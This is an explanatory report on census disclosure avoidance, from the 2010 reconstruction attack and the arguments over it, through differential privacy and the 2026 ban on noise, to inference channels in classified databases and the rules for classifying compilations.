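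Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the bureau had never worked out how many matches to expect by chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and picked ages and sexes at random. Someone on the block had the same exact age and sex 52.6 percent of the time. Guessing that a person has the block's most common race and ethnicity is right 77.8 percent of the time. Combining the two gives a match on all four characteristics 40.9 percent of the time, not far below the bureau's figure.

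They found more evidence in the bureau's own results. Reconstruction should work best on small blocks, but the match rate was three times as high on large ones, where a random description is more likely to fit someone. When the bureau repeated the experiment after moving half of all households to different blocks, the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent, so it is a poor measure of how exposed the real residents are.

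Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation overstates the role of chance because it lets many guesses match the same person. If a block has one 34-year-old woman and a random reconstruction contains three, the simulation would count three matches. The bureau's method lets each real person match only once.

The results for small blocks are a better reason to doubt that chance explains all the matches. On blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses of age and sex were right only 2.6 percent of the time, while the bureau matched just over 20 percent of its records on all four characteristics. Ruggles and Van Riper suggest that the difference arises because the block tables give most ages in five-year groups, so a random guess within a group has a one-in-five chance of being right. But that means the attacker already had the correct age group. They themselves note that anyone can rearrange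 one of the published tables into individual records with "near-perfect accuracy", apart from exact ages.

The objection that matches could arise by chance discredits the 46 percent match rate as evidence of a threat, but it doesn't apply to blocks where the tables allow only one solution.

### Many reconstructions of the same tract

Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a single reconstruction proves nothing when many others fit the same tables. In one Wyoming tract, 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 lived on nine different blocks. The tract tables show that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29, but not which ages belong to which block. There are 308,880 ways to assign these ages to the men. Some only swap ages between men on the same block, which leaves the block's records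 unchanged, but thousands of different reconstructions remain.

He then made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age group and linked each one to an invented list of residents. He could link 76 to 81 percent of the records in each reconstruction, close to the 77 percent the bureau reported nationally. But on average, two reconstructions gave the same identity to only 16 percent of the records, and no record received the same identity in all ten. A high link rate is therefore not evidence that the links are correct.

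All this variation comes from the exact year of age. The later analysis uses 38 age groups instead, which put all 13 men in "25 to 29" and reduce the 308,880 assignments to one. Muralidhar's tract also has 26 blocks with only one man in this age group. His test often failed to link these men because a reconstruction had given them the wrong year of age. An attacker who matched on age group would link them every time and could then read their race from the block tables.

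His objection is stronger for people who share a sex and age group with their neighbours. One block in the tract had ten men aged 25 to 29, with four combinations of race and ethnicity among them. The tables show which combinations are present but not which man has which.

Muralidhar adds that the bureau could answer any claimed identification by producing another reconstruction that contradicts it. If a block has only one solution, the bureau can't do that and can only say that it may have swapped the record.

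### Guessing the majority

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, showed that an attacker could do just as well without reconstruction. He guessed that each adult had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This method required only an address, covered 98 percent of people, and was right 75 percent of the time. The bureau's attack was equally accurate, but it covered only 85 percent of people and required their age and sex. For 11 percent of people, the simple guess was almost always right because everyone on their block had the same race and ethnicity.

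Francis made these guesses from a version of the 2010 data that the bureau had protected with differential privacy, but he didn't conclude that the protection had failed. The bureau intends people to draw such conclusions from its figures, and its handbook gives the example of guessing that a Montana resident is White because 89.4 percent of people there are. He thought the mistake was to count such guesses as breaches when the attacker used a more complicated method to make them.

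Focusing on people outside the majority answers this objection, because guessing the majority is wrong for all of them. The focus also reflects Abowd and colleagues' definition of a breach, under which an inference violates someone's confidentiality only if it depends on that person's own answers. In principle, one can test this by deleting the person's record, republishing all the tables and seeing whether the attacker does worse.

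They illustrate this with a block of 20 men, 12 of them White and non-Hispanic. All the men are 20 years old except one, a Hispanic White man of 21. If the bureau deleted the record of one of the 12, an attacker's guess about him would hardly change. If it deleted the 21-year-old's record, the attacker would have no record to link to him. With that record included, the attacker learns his ethnicity for certain, apart from the possibility of a swap.

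### What counts as a disclosure

The two sides have moved closer on the principle. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, also compare what an attacker can infer about someone with what anyone could predict if that person's record were missing. They complain that the bureau's researchers never made this comparison. Abowd and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding, because they would have had to swap, tabulate and reconstruct the census again for each person they removed. Instead they compared the attack with two simple guesses, the block's majority and a random choice in proportion to the block's mix.

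Francis and Wagner propose using the best prediction about a person that could be made from everyone else's original records, which avoids repeating the whole process. Such a prediction might narrow the gap. If a girl's parents are the only other Asian residents of her block, their records and shared address would make her race easy to guess. Surnames, which the experiment left out, can also suggest race or ethnicity. These clues seem unlikely to produce 95 percent accuracy for most people who differ from their neighbours, but the published comparison doesn't rule it out.

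The simple guesses can also hide real breaches. Guessing the majority is always right for someone who lives alone on a block, but only because the bureau published that person's own race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the damage by treating block-level race figures as harmless.

An attacker's success rate would also differ somewhat from 95 percent, because the researchers used confidential census answers to identify people outside the majority. An attacker would have only the rebuilt records, and would sometimes pick a majority resident whose household's record had been swapped with a minority household's.

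Researchers agree less about whether this matters. Ruggles and Van Riper think basic census facts are not very sensitive and are often easy to find in voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues respond that commercial databases often lack information about children, and that other census tables could expose same-sex couples or tenants in overcrowded homes. They explain how to add household relationships to the reconstruction but didn't do it, so their results don't show how accurately an attacker could learn those more sensitive facts.

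Federal law protects census answers whether or not they are sensitive, and it allows the bureau to publish statistics only if they do not disclose what a particular respondent reported. But the provisions that Abowd and colleagues quote set no threshold for how certain an attacker must be for an inference to count as disclosure. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that an intruder couldn't tell which inferences were true, and swapping still leaves some doubt about every record. Abowd and colleagues treat the failure of confidentiality as a matter of degree, measured by how often an attacker is right. An outsider would ordinarily need something like a small survey to estimate that rate, but the bureau has now published it.

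## Why did the Census Bureau adopt differential privacy, and why was noise banned in 2026?

The bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). The main reason was its attempt to rebuild the 2010 census. The bureau also had to keep the swapping rate and rules secret, so people who used the figures couldn't work out how much error swapping had added. With differential privacy, it could publish its software and settings and keep only the random numbers secret.

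The Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned noise in June 2026, arguing that noise had undermined public confidence in the statistics. Critics say the bureau must now publish less, protect people less well, or both.

### From the nation down to the block

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system produced the redistricting data, the block-level figures that states use to draw voting districts. These figures sort people by type of residence, race, ethnicity and whether they are of voting age. That gives 2,016 possible combinations for each of 5.9 million blocks, or nearly 12 billion counts. Nearly all the counts are zero because the country has far fewer people than that.

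The program first adds random noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. The noise follows a whole-number version of the bell curve centred on zero, so an empty category may get a count of −3. Each level has its own noisy counts because errors build up when someone adds blocks together. If 100 blocks each had noise with a standard deviation of 5, their total would typically be off by about 50, but a separate noisy count of the whole area could be off by only about 5.

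Every noisy count uses some of the privacy budget, so the bureau had to divide the budget among the six levels and among the tables at each level. Mapmakers benefit most when it goes to blocks and detailed race categories, while demographers who estimate the population each year would rather it went to counties and ages.

Next, the program turns the noisy counts into whole numbers that are never negative and always add up. It starts with the nation, then fits the states to the national figures, the counties to their state, and so on down. Suppose a block group has 50 residents after this adjustment and its two blocks have noisy counts of 53 and −2. The closest whole numbers that add up to 50 without going below zero are 50 and 0. At the lowest level, the program writes one artificial record for each person. The bureau makes all the tables from those records, so the tables agree.

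This adjustment biases the counts. The noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but a true count of zero can only go up. Since the totals above it are already fixed, the people added to empty categories must be subtracted from fuller ones. Abowd and colleagues found these errors the hardest part of the system to control.

The bureau published each state's exact population, which determines its seats in the House of Representatives, and the exact number of homes on each block. It also published exact counts of each type of occupied shared residence, such as prisons and dormitories, so a prison appears on the right block but with a noisy number of inmates. Publishing an exact figure amounts to an infinite privacy loss, and the bureau leaves these figures out of its privacy accounts.

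### The budget and the test

The US Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) gives ε as 17.14 for the redistricting data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing units. The bureau measured its privacy budget with a related quantity, ρ (rho), and set it at 2.63 for the redistricting data. It looked for the smallest budget that met its accuracy targets. For example, in areas with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the census count at least 95 percent of the time. According to *Final demonstration census data*, the combined ε rose from 12.2 in the April 2021 test data to 19.61 in the final version.

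These are large values. At ε = 17.14, one person's answers could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million, so the limit rules out very little. But that factor is close to the worst case. The bureau calculated ε so that the chance of a greater privacy loss is at most one in ten billion, and with bell-shaped noise the typical loss is much smaller.

In their 2025 paper, Abowd and colleagues tested the protection by running the 2020 system on the 2010 records, using the settings for the more detailed tables, and repeating their attack. They did the same with two versions of swapping. The results below are for the 3.4 million people most exposed in the original experiment and assume the attacker has a census-quality list.

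| Protection | People linked to a record | Race and ethnicity correct | Accuracy of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 system | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 78% |
| 2020 system | 671,000 | 147,000 | 22% |

The attack on the 2020 system did hardly better than guessing at random in proportion to the mix of people on the block, which is right 20 percent of the time.

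The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping. In 2010 the bureau was more likely to swap households on small blocks, but the experimental versions weren't designed that way, which helps explain why swapping 5 percent of homes protected people less well than the 2010 system. Heavy swapping reduced correct identifications in this group by about a third, although the bureau's 2021 fact sheet reported "essentially no impact". It still left more than 1.5 million correct identifications, and it made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did.

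### Why suppression spreads

The bureau also considered returning to suppression, its main method until 1980. Suppose a town has three blocks and the bureau withholds any count of 1 or 2.

| | White | Black | Asian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 20 | 7 | hidden | 29 |
| Block 2 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 29 |
| Block 3 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 45 | 21 | 16 | 82 |

Anyone can recover the hidden count from its row, since 29 − 20 − 7 = 2. If the bureau also hides the 7, anyone can still recover the count from the Asian column, since 16 − 6 − 8 = 2. If it hides the 6 as well, anyone can recover the 7 from the Black column and then the 2 from the first row. The bureau therefore has to hide the 9 too. Hiding these three harmless counts to protect the first is called complementary suppression, and in total it removes four of the table's nine entries.

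The hidden count could now be anything from 0 to 8. But a reader who knows the rule also knows that at least one of the four hidden counts is 1 or 2, so this count must be 1, 2, 6, 7 or 8. If a local health department publishes the number of Black residents on block 2, the reader can work out all four. Abowd and colleagues warned in 2022 that such knowledge may become public long after an agency has published its tables.

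The US Census Bureau's *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy* (2021) applied the 1980 rules to the 2010 redistricting data. The rules would have withheld the table of adults by race for more than 84 percent of blocks, block groups and tracts. This test didn't include complementary suppression, so full protection would have required withholding even more data. States need block figures to draw districts of equal population, and the bureau concluded that suppression would make this impossible.

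### Objections to the 2020 data

Noise distorts figures most for small blocks and for small minorities in rural counties. Adding noise separately to counts of people and homes makes the problem worse. Abowd and colleagues caution that dividing residents by occupied homes gives an unreliable household size in sparsely populated areas.

Early test data alarmed many users, who feared they couldn't draw voting districts from it. Alabama officials sued in 2021 to block the system, but the case was later dropped, and states drew their maps from the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The bureau told critics that the data met its accuracy targets for every congressional and state legislative district. This is less reassuring for blocks and very small towns than for large districts.

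Others doubted that the bureau needed the system. Francis found "no compelling evidence" for it in the 2010 experiment, though the later results for people who differ from their neighbours weaken that argument. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of redistricting, called the system's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) said confidentiality was important but should not override the public's need for useful data.

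### The order of June 2026

Department Administrative Order 216-26 took effect on 4 June 2026. It makes accurate and objective information the "primary objective" and declares any use of noise infusion inconsistent with the department's policies. It puts coarsening first and allows suppression only if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

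The Department of Commerce defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by adding random values to some entries. The Census Bureau interprets the ban as also covering synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones, and swapping, which moves real values around instead of adding random ones. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that bureau leaders still consider random subsampling and probabilistic rounding permissible. Probabilistic rounding might turn a count of 2 into 0 three times out of five and into 5 the other two times.

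A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked. Bureau leaders said at a conference in August that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. They described a trade-off between detail, accuracy and confidentiality, and said the department was now prioritizing accuracy.

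Supporters of the ban consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*. They have a point, since a reader who sees "5 to 9" knows that the bureau's count lies in that range, but can't be sure of that from a noisy 7. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) was about to adopt noise when the order came, and switched to aggregation and rounding instead. It says it can now publish more data, but it is comparing these methods with its old ones, not with the noise it had planned to use.

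But coarse figures aren't necessarily more accurate. If the bureau rounded the table above to the nearest ten, block 2 would appear to have ten White and ten Asian residents, when the real numbers are 14 and 6. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, argues that modern methods often give more accurate data than rounding, and says that even critics of the 2020 system are worried about the order.

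Coarse tables can also reveal small counts when someone combines them. Suppose one table merges blocks 1 and 2 and reports 8 Asian residents, while a table for a school district merges blocks 2 and 3 and reports 14. If the town consists of these three blocks and has 16 Asian residents, block 1 must have 2. The bureau can prevent this by using the same merged areas in every table, but then it can't give separate figures for school districts and voting districts whose boundaries cross.

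The confidentiality law hasn't changed. George Cook, the bureau's acting director, said it still forbids publishing information that would allow reidentification, including through reconstruction. If the bureau can't reduce confidentiality and has to put accuracy first, it has to publish less detail. Desfontaines likewise argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away tools doesn't remove the trade-off.

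Critics also object to how the department made the decision. The order took effect without public comment, and Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) argues that it overrides the agencies' technical expertise. Several speakers at the August conference accepted that ranking accuracy above detail is a policy choice but thought statisticians should choose the methods. Jarosz and colleagues suspect another motive, because leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity.

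### What has changed so far

The first major delay affected the American Community Survey, which provides yearly local figures on income, housing and dozens of other topics. On 4 August, the US Census Bureau said it had not yet set a date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was looking for methods that complied with the order (*Census Bureau Releases Schedule for Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Statistics*, 2026). A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, urged the department to resolve the problem.

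The bureau released the 2025 estimates on 29 October (US Census Bureau, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates*, 2026), about seven weeks later in the year than the 11 September date it had scheduled for the 2024 estimates (US Census Bureau, *Census Bureau to Host Embargo for the 2024 American Community Survey*, 2025). The 1-year estimates were also the easier ones to protect, because they cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set (US Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates*, 2026).

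The US Census Bureau has not yet released the five-year estimates that combine data from 2021 to 2025. On 4 December, *Census Bureau Statement on 2021-2025 American Community Survey 5-Year Estimates* (2026) gave January 2027 as the target. The data for four of those five years already contain noise, which the bureau is allowed to keep as long as it adds no more. The first five-year release without any noise will cover 2025 to 2029.

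The 2030 census is a harder problem, because it covers everyone and reports on much smaller areas. The bureau plans to publish a demonstration product in mid-2027 that will include simulated unprotected records, so that outside researchers can measure both accuracy and protection. Bureau leaders warned that the last redistricting data without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no figures for the voting-age population, and block data for only some areas. Abowd expects that most mapmakers will find the data unusable if coarsening is the only protection. A new administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the bureau is already redesigning its methods to comply.

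## How do databases that hold classified records deal with inference?

Unlike a purely statistical database, a multilevel database lets users see individual records. Each item has a level, such as Unclassified or Secret, and users see only the items their clearance covers. Designers can attach levels to whole tables, rows, columns, or single entries.

These levels block direct access but not deduction. Suppose an uncleared user can see one captain's salary, while the other captains' salaries are Secret. If rank determines salary, the user can work out what all the captains earn. Su and Ozsoyoglu analyse such dependencies in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (1991). In another of their examples, a user who knows that all warships carry the same weapons can fill in the hidden entries for one ship from the visible entries for another.

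Researchers call a path from lower-level data to a higher-level fact an inference channel. In a survey collected by Burns (1993) in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, Sushil Jajodia distinguishes it from a covert channel, which needs a person or program at the higher level to pass information down. An inference channel needs only a user at the lower level. Even a database with the strictest US government security rating of the time would therefore not be safe from inference.

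### When only the pairing is secret

Sometimes names and salaries are both unclassified and only the link between them is Secret. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel describe a design for this case in the same volume. One open table lists employee numbers, names and addresses, and another lists salaries under unrelated serial numbers. A Secret table records which serial number belongs to which employee, so uncleared users can read both open tables but can't join them.

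This protection is easy to undo by accident. Suppose someone adds start dates to the salary table. The dates aren't sensitive, but Ann's colleagues remember when she joined, and if nobody else joined that day, they can find her salary. Moving the dates to the table of names solves the problem, but a program that checks only the database would miss it, because the database doesn't record what colleagues remember. Lunt also warned that if both open tables are sorted in the same order, a reader can match them row by row.

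### Raising the level of one link

The most direct way to close an inference channel is to raise the classification level of an item in the chain. In the captains' case, the owner could make the visible salary Secret or hide everyone's rank. But Ashby and colleagues point out that some facts are already public and that the law requires the government to publish others. Raising an item's level can also open a new channel, since people who used to see the item may notice that it has disappeared.

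Higher classification levels also keep information from people who need it. In Jajodia's example, the destinations of certain planes are Secret, but the fuel needed to reach each destination is not. Anyone who knows how much fuel a plane needs can narrow down where it is going. Making the fuel figures Secret would require Secret clearance for everyone who fuels the planes. Since many destinations require the same amount of fuel, Jajodia suggests tolerating this small leak. A trusted user can copy the planes and their fuel needs into a separate table and release it at the Confidential level. The copy is not updated automatically, because updates would let lower-level users detect changes in the Secret data, so it gradually goes out of date.

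Ideally, an owner would close every inference channel and leave as much data as possible open. Su showed that this is NP-complete for channels that arise from dependencies, such as the one between rank and salary. Chin and Ozsoyoglu had found a similar result for an auditor trying to release as much harmless information as possible. The owner could instead make everything Secret and clear every user, which would remove the need for inference but let all users read information they shouldn't see.

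### Two versions of the same row

Users can also learn secrets by trying to change a database. Suppose a Secret row records that flight 101 is going to an air base abroad. A clerk who can't see that row tries to enter flight 101 with a domestic destination. Databases normally allow only one row per flight number. If the system refuses the entry, the clerk learns that a hidden flight 101 exists. If it replaces the hidden row, it lets someone without a clearance destroy Secret data.

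Denning, Lunt and others proposed polyinstantiation in 1987 to avoid both outcomes. The system keeps both rows and includes the classification level in the key that identifies each one.

| Level | Flight | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 101 | Domestic airport |
| Secret | 101 | Air base abroad |

The lower row can also be a deliberate cover story. University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a set of lecture slides, notes that an entry marked "not released" leaks information by showing that something is hidden. In 1991, the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command was building a system that needed cover stories, such as a false destination for a mission. Cover stories, like the lies in controlled query evaluation, have to fit what readers already know.

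Polyinstantiation removes the guarantee that each flight has one row and one destination. When versions conflicted, the Airlift Command treated the higher-level one as more valid and showed cleared users only that version. Updates are harder, and researchers at the 1991 workshop where Jajodia presented his survey disagreed about what should happen when a cleared user changes a flight that has several versions.

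Most rules that keep data consistent have the same problem. The National Computer Security Center warned in a companion to the report by Ashby and colleagues that enforcing such a rule across levels will usually create a channel. For example, if an uncleared user tries to delete a table that contains hidden rows, a refusal reveals that the rows exist. Rules for assigning levels can leak too. If the system automatically reclassifies every flight to Baghdad as Top Secret, uncleared users can work this out by watching which of their entries disappear. Oracle's multilevel product let customers choose between security and integrity for each table.

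### Checking the design or checking each query

A design-time check looks for inference channels before people start using the database. SRI International, a research institute, built a tool, DISSECT, that looked for tables connected by both a higher-level path and a lower-level one. For example, the link between a project and its client might be Secret, while open tables show which building each project uses and which client pays for each building. DISSECT could find the open path and raise the level of part of it, taking into account how undesirable the designer had rated each change. But a person still had to decide whether the two paths meant the same thing, since a client might pay for a building that also houses other clients' projects.

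Such a tool can miss patterns that exist only in the data. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a project page from the University of California, Davis, points out that users can exploit dependencies in the stored values as well as in the database's design. For instance, job title might determine salary among junior staff, even though it doesn't in general.

A check made when a user submits a query can take account of the stored values and what the user has already seen. In *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines* (1987), Thuraisingham proposed adding to the database management system a program that draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. A later project, LOCK Data Views, recorded which files had been used to answer users with lower clearances. Once those files were enough to reveal something more sensitive, the system could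 raise the classification of the next answer.

Ashby and colleagues thought this kind of auditing might be too cumbersome in practice. It also detects only some kinds of inference, requires someone to decide how long to keep histories, and does nothing about users who pool what they have read.

Jajodia describes a simpler query-time protection against questions that depend on hidden data. Suppose an open table lists employees and their projects, and a Secret table lists certain projects and their types. An uncleared user asks for every employee whose project appears in the Secret table. The answer contains only unclassified names, but it reveals which projects are in the hidden table. The system can prevent this by computing the answer only from data that the user may see.

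Garvey and colleagues explain that a program can determine whether a channel exists when a database contains only simple statements, although the search may take a lot of computation. If the database contains general rules, such as "all birds can fly", and they are complicated enough, no program can do this in every case. A program will eventually find a channel if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't.

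### The telephone book

These checks need a specific secret to test for, so they can't be applied to the intelligence agency's classified book of unclassified telephone numbers until someone decides what secret classifying the book is meant to protect. Teresa Lunt argued in *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies* (1989) that many supposed aggregation problems are inference problems or labelling mistakes.

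A labelling mistake can look like an aggregation problem. In a database of names and salaries, for example, the sensitive information is the link between each person and their salary, which is why a list of both seems more sensitive than either list alone. If the designer stores that link separately and labels it Secret, the combined list needs no special rule.

In other cases, the collection is sensitive because of what a reader could infer from it. Ashby and colleagues imagine a technology company where any one employee's degree is unclassified, but all the degrees together could reveal which critical technologies the company works on. A rule based only on the number of records is not enough, because the degrees of three specialists in a rare field could reveal more than those of a hundred general engineers. Similarly, hiding the combat units in the list of US Army units might not hide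 the army's fighting strength if a reader can estimate it from the communications units.

Officials often set the classification by the number of records anyway. Victoria Ashby found army systems in which a group of more than five records was Secret and a smaller group was unclassified. Some researchers at the 1991 workshop objected, much as Lunt had, that the real secret was what someone could infer from the records. Users can also easily evade a limit on each query by making several queries.

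A database owner can enforce a total limit by dividing the data. If a directory has 1,000 entries and more than 300 together are sensitive, the owner can split it into ten blocks of 100 and give each user three. But users may need a number from a fourth block, and two people with different blocks have 600 entries between them. The owner can instead classify the whole directory and have an operator give out individual numbers to callers who know the person's name and workplace, but this stops working if there are too many calls.

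*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposed naming the specific secrets in a database and limiting how much of each one a user can see. The system records which rows a user has seen, so seeing the same row twice counts only once. It also recognises different descriptions of the same people. If Building 1 houses all of Division A and nobody else, a user can't avoid a limit on Building 1 by asking about Division A. The method worked only for single tables and simple conditions, and someone still had to choose the limits.

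Catherine Meadows and some other researchers thought that rules based on the size of a collection were fundamentally unsound. Ashby and colleagues explain such rules as a compromise between protecting the whole collection and letting people use its parts. Whether officials have the legal authority to classify such a collection is a separate question.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms have a different reason to base access on what someone has already read. An analyst who knows one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this professional rule into a mathematical model.

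The model groups each company's files into a dataset and puts the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. Analysts may open any file unless they have already opened a file on a different company in the same class. Sandhu (1992) gives the example of a new consultant who can start with any company. After reading about bank A, the consultant can't read about any other bank but can still choose any oil company.

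To apply the rule, the system keeps a table of which users have opened which files. As with a simulatable auditor, users can predict the system's refusals from their own history, so they learn nothing about a file's contents from a refusal.

A fixed clearance can't do the same job, because it shows only what people may read, and the system also needs a record of what they have read. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over the files on a bank, the system has to check whether the colleague has already read about a rival bank.

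The firm also needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. That may not be enough, because analysts choose freely which companies to read about. If five analysts cover five car makers and all of them also choose oil company A, none of them can read about oil company B.

Information can still leak through files that several analysts share. One analyst might read about oil company A and copy the information into a bank's file, where a colleague who works on oil company B can see it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid analysts from writing to a company's files if they can read confidential information about any other company. This rule stops the leak, but an analyst who has read about both a bank and an oil company can't write to either one's files. Information that no longer identifies a company is exempt from these restrictions.

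The Chinese Wall prevents a conflict of interest by allowing an analyst to see only one of two oil companies' files. Ashby and colleagues point out that this is not an aggregation problem, because the two files need not be more sensitive together than separately.

The model also assumes that users know only what they have read on the system. An analyst who learned bank B's plans in a previous job starts with an empty history and can open bank A's files.

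### Why nobody could list what users know

Jajodia wrote that it is "impossible to determine precisely what a user 'knows.'" People know different things, and they keep learning after the designer has assigned the levels. Much of what they know, such as a colleague's start date, is too ordinary for anyone to record as a security risk. They can also combine facts in unexpected ways. *A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) found 127 strategies in 63 sources, and each can work with many different facts.

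Garvey and colleagues suggested starting from the secret instead and working backwards to find what a user would have to know to deduce it. In the salary example, knowing an employee's name and start date could be enough if few people share either. A security officer then only has to judge whether users are likely to know those facts. The method can also rate the difficulty of each assumption and each step, so the officer can concentrate on the easiest deductions. But these ratings depend on estimates of what people know, which are hard to make.

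Donald Marks proposed checking only the two ends of a chain of reasoning. If everyone whose open record lists Building 7 also has a Secret record for the same project, the system would treat this as a possible channel, even if the reasoning that connects the two facts relies on knowledge from outside the database. Marks argued that if the data contain no such pattern, no chain of reasoning can connect the two facts. But the pattern may be a coincidence, in which case the system restricts harmless data. And if only nine of the ten people in the building work on the project, the pattern disappears, but a user could still make a very good guess.

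In *Web-Based Inference Detection* (2007), Staddon, Golle and Zimny used the public Web as a proxy for outside knowledge. Their tools extract keywords from a document before its release, search for pages that contain some of them, and look on those pages for related words that the document leaves out. A person then reviews any inference that seems dangerous. This can uncover connections that a reviewer would not have thought of, but it can't find facts that users know but nobody has put online.

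## When may unclassified facts be classified because they are compiled?

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if the compilation reveals "an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual facts must not already reveal it.

Suppose one unclassified memo gives the date when an army unit will need transport planes, and another names the country whose language its soldiers are learning. A file containing both memos shows where the unit is going and when. Neither memo shows both on its own, so an official could classify the file and leave each memo unclassified.

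### The three conditions

A compilation can be classified only if it reveals a new relationship, so its length alone is not a reason to classify it. An official who wants to classify the intelligence agency's telephone book has to identify what the whole book reveals, as Ashby and colleagues advised.

The new relationship must also pass every test that applies to an ordinary secret. The government must own, produce or control the information, and it must concern one of eight subjects, such as military plans, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of installations. An authorised official must be able to describe the damage expected from its release. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials must leave it unclassified. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

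Finally, the relationship must not be visible in any single item. If the memo about the planes also named the destination, the file would reveal nothing more than the memo, and an official would have to consider classifying the memo itself.

The order defines a compilation as a collection of existing unclassified items, so section 1.7(e) doesn't cover whether many Confidential items together should be Secret. The section permits classifying a compilation but doesn't require it.

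The order was still in force in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* criticised the government for relying almost entirely on executive orders for its secrecy rules. As of July 2026, the regulation that implements the order still contained the test of an additional association or relationship.

### How the rule developed

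American presidents have set the classification rules by executive order since 1951. The table shows how the five most recent versions dealt with combinations, doubtful cases, and information the government had already declassified and released.

| Version | Combinations | Doubtful cases | Reclassifying released information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, Carter | No explicit rule | Leave unclassified | Forbidden |
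| 1982, Reagan | Officials may consider harm "in the context of other information" | Protect for up to 30 days while an authorised official decides | Allowed if the agency can reasonably recover it |
| 1995, Clinton | A compilation must reveal a new relationship | Leave unclassified | Forbidden |
| 2003, Bush | Same as 1995 | No rule | Allowed if the agency can reasonably recover it |
| 2009, Obama | Same as 1995 | Leave unclassified | Allowed only to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage", and if the agency can recover it without drawing attention to it |

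In *An Overview of Executive Order 12356* (1982), Gerald Schroeder, a Justice Department attorney, called the order's wording about context the "mosaic" theory of classification. He wrote that nothing in the order was intended to let officials classify more than before. But critics said the order as a whole reversed a 30-year trend towards narrower secrecy rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*.

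The 1982 wording applied to any item that could do harm in combination with something else, and it did not require officials to identify a new relationship. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12958* (1995) dropped the phrase about context from its classification standards and introduced the present test for compilations. President Bush's amended version of the order (2003) gave the rule its current number, 1.7(e), and hardly changed its wording. President Obama's order kept the rule. The rule on doubtful cases has changed more often, and it matters a great deal for compilations because officials can seldom be sure what a reader will infer from one.

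### Who decides

Only officials with original classification authority may classify information for the first time. Other employees apply those decisions to the documents they write, which is called derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones.

Under the Information Security Oversight Office's regulation, an employee may classify a compilation derivatively if existing guidance covers the combination. If the compilation reveals something the guidance doesn't cover, the employee must refer it to an official with original classification authority. The order requires the employee to protect the material in the meantime and gives the responsible agency 30 days to decide.

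An agency may classify a compilation after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, if it has not already officially released the information. The agency must then decide document by document, and the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part in the decisions or direct them.

### What classification guides say about combinations

Most of the guidance is in security classification guides, which list the facts about a subject that employees must protect. The regulation requires a guide to list these facts precisely, with a classification level and a reason for each. This is difficult to do precisely when the secret depends on how many items appear together.

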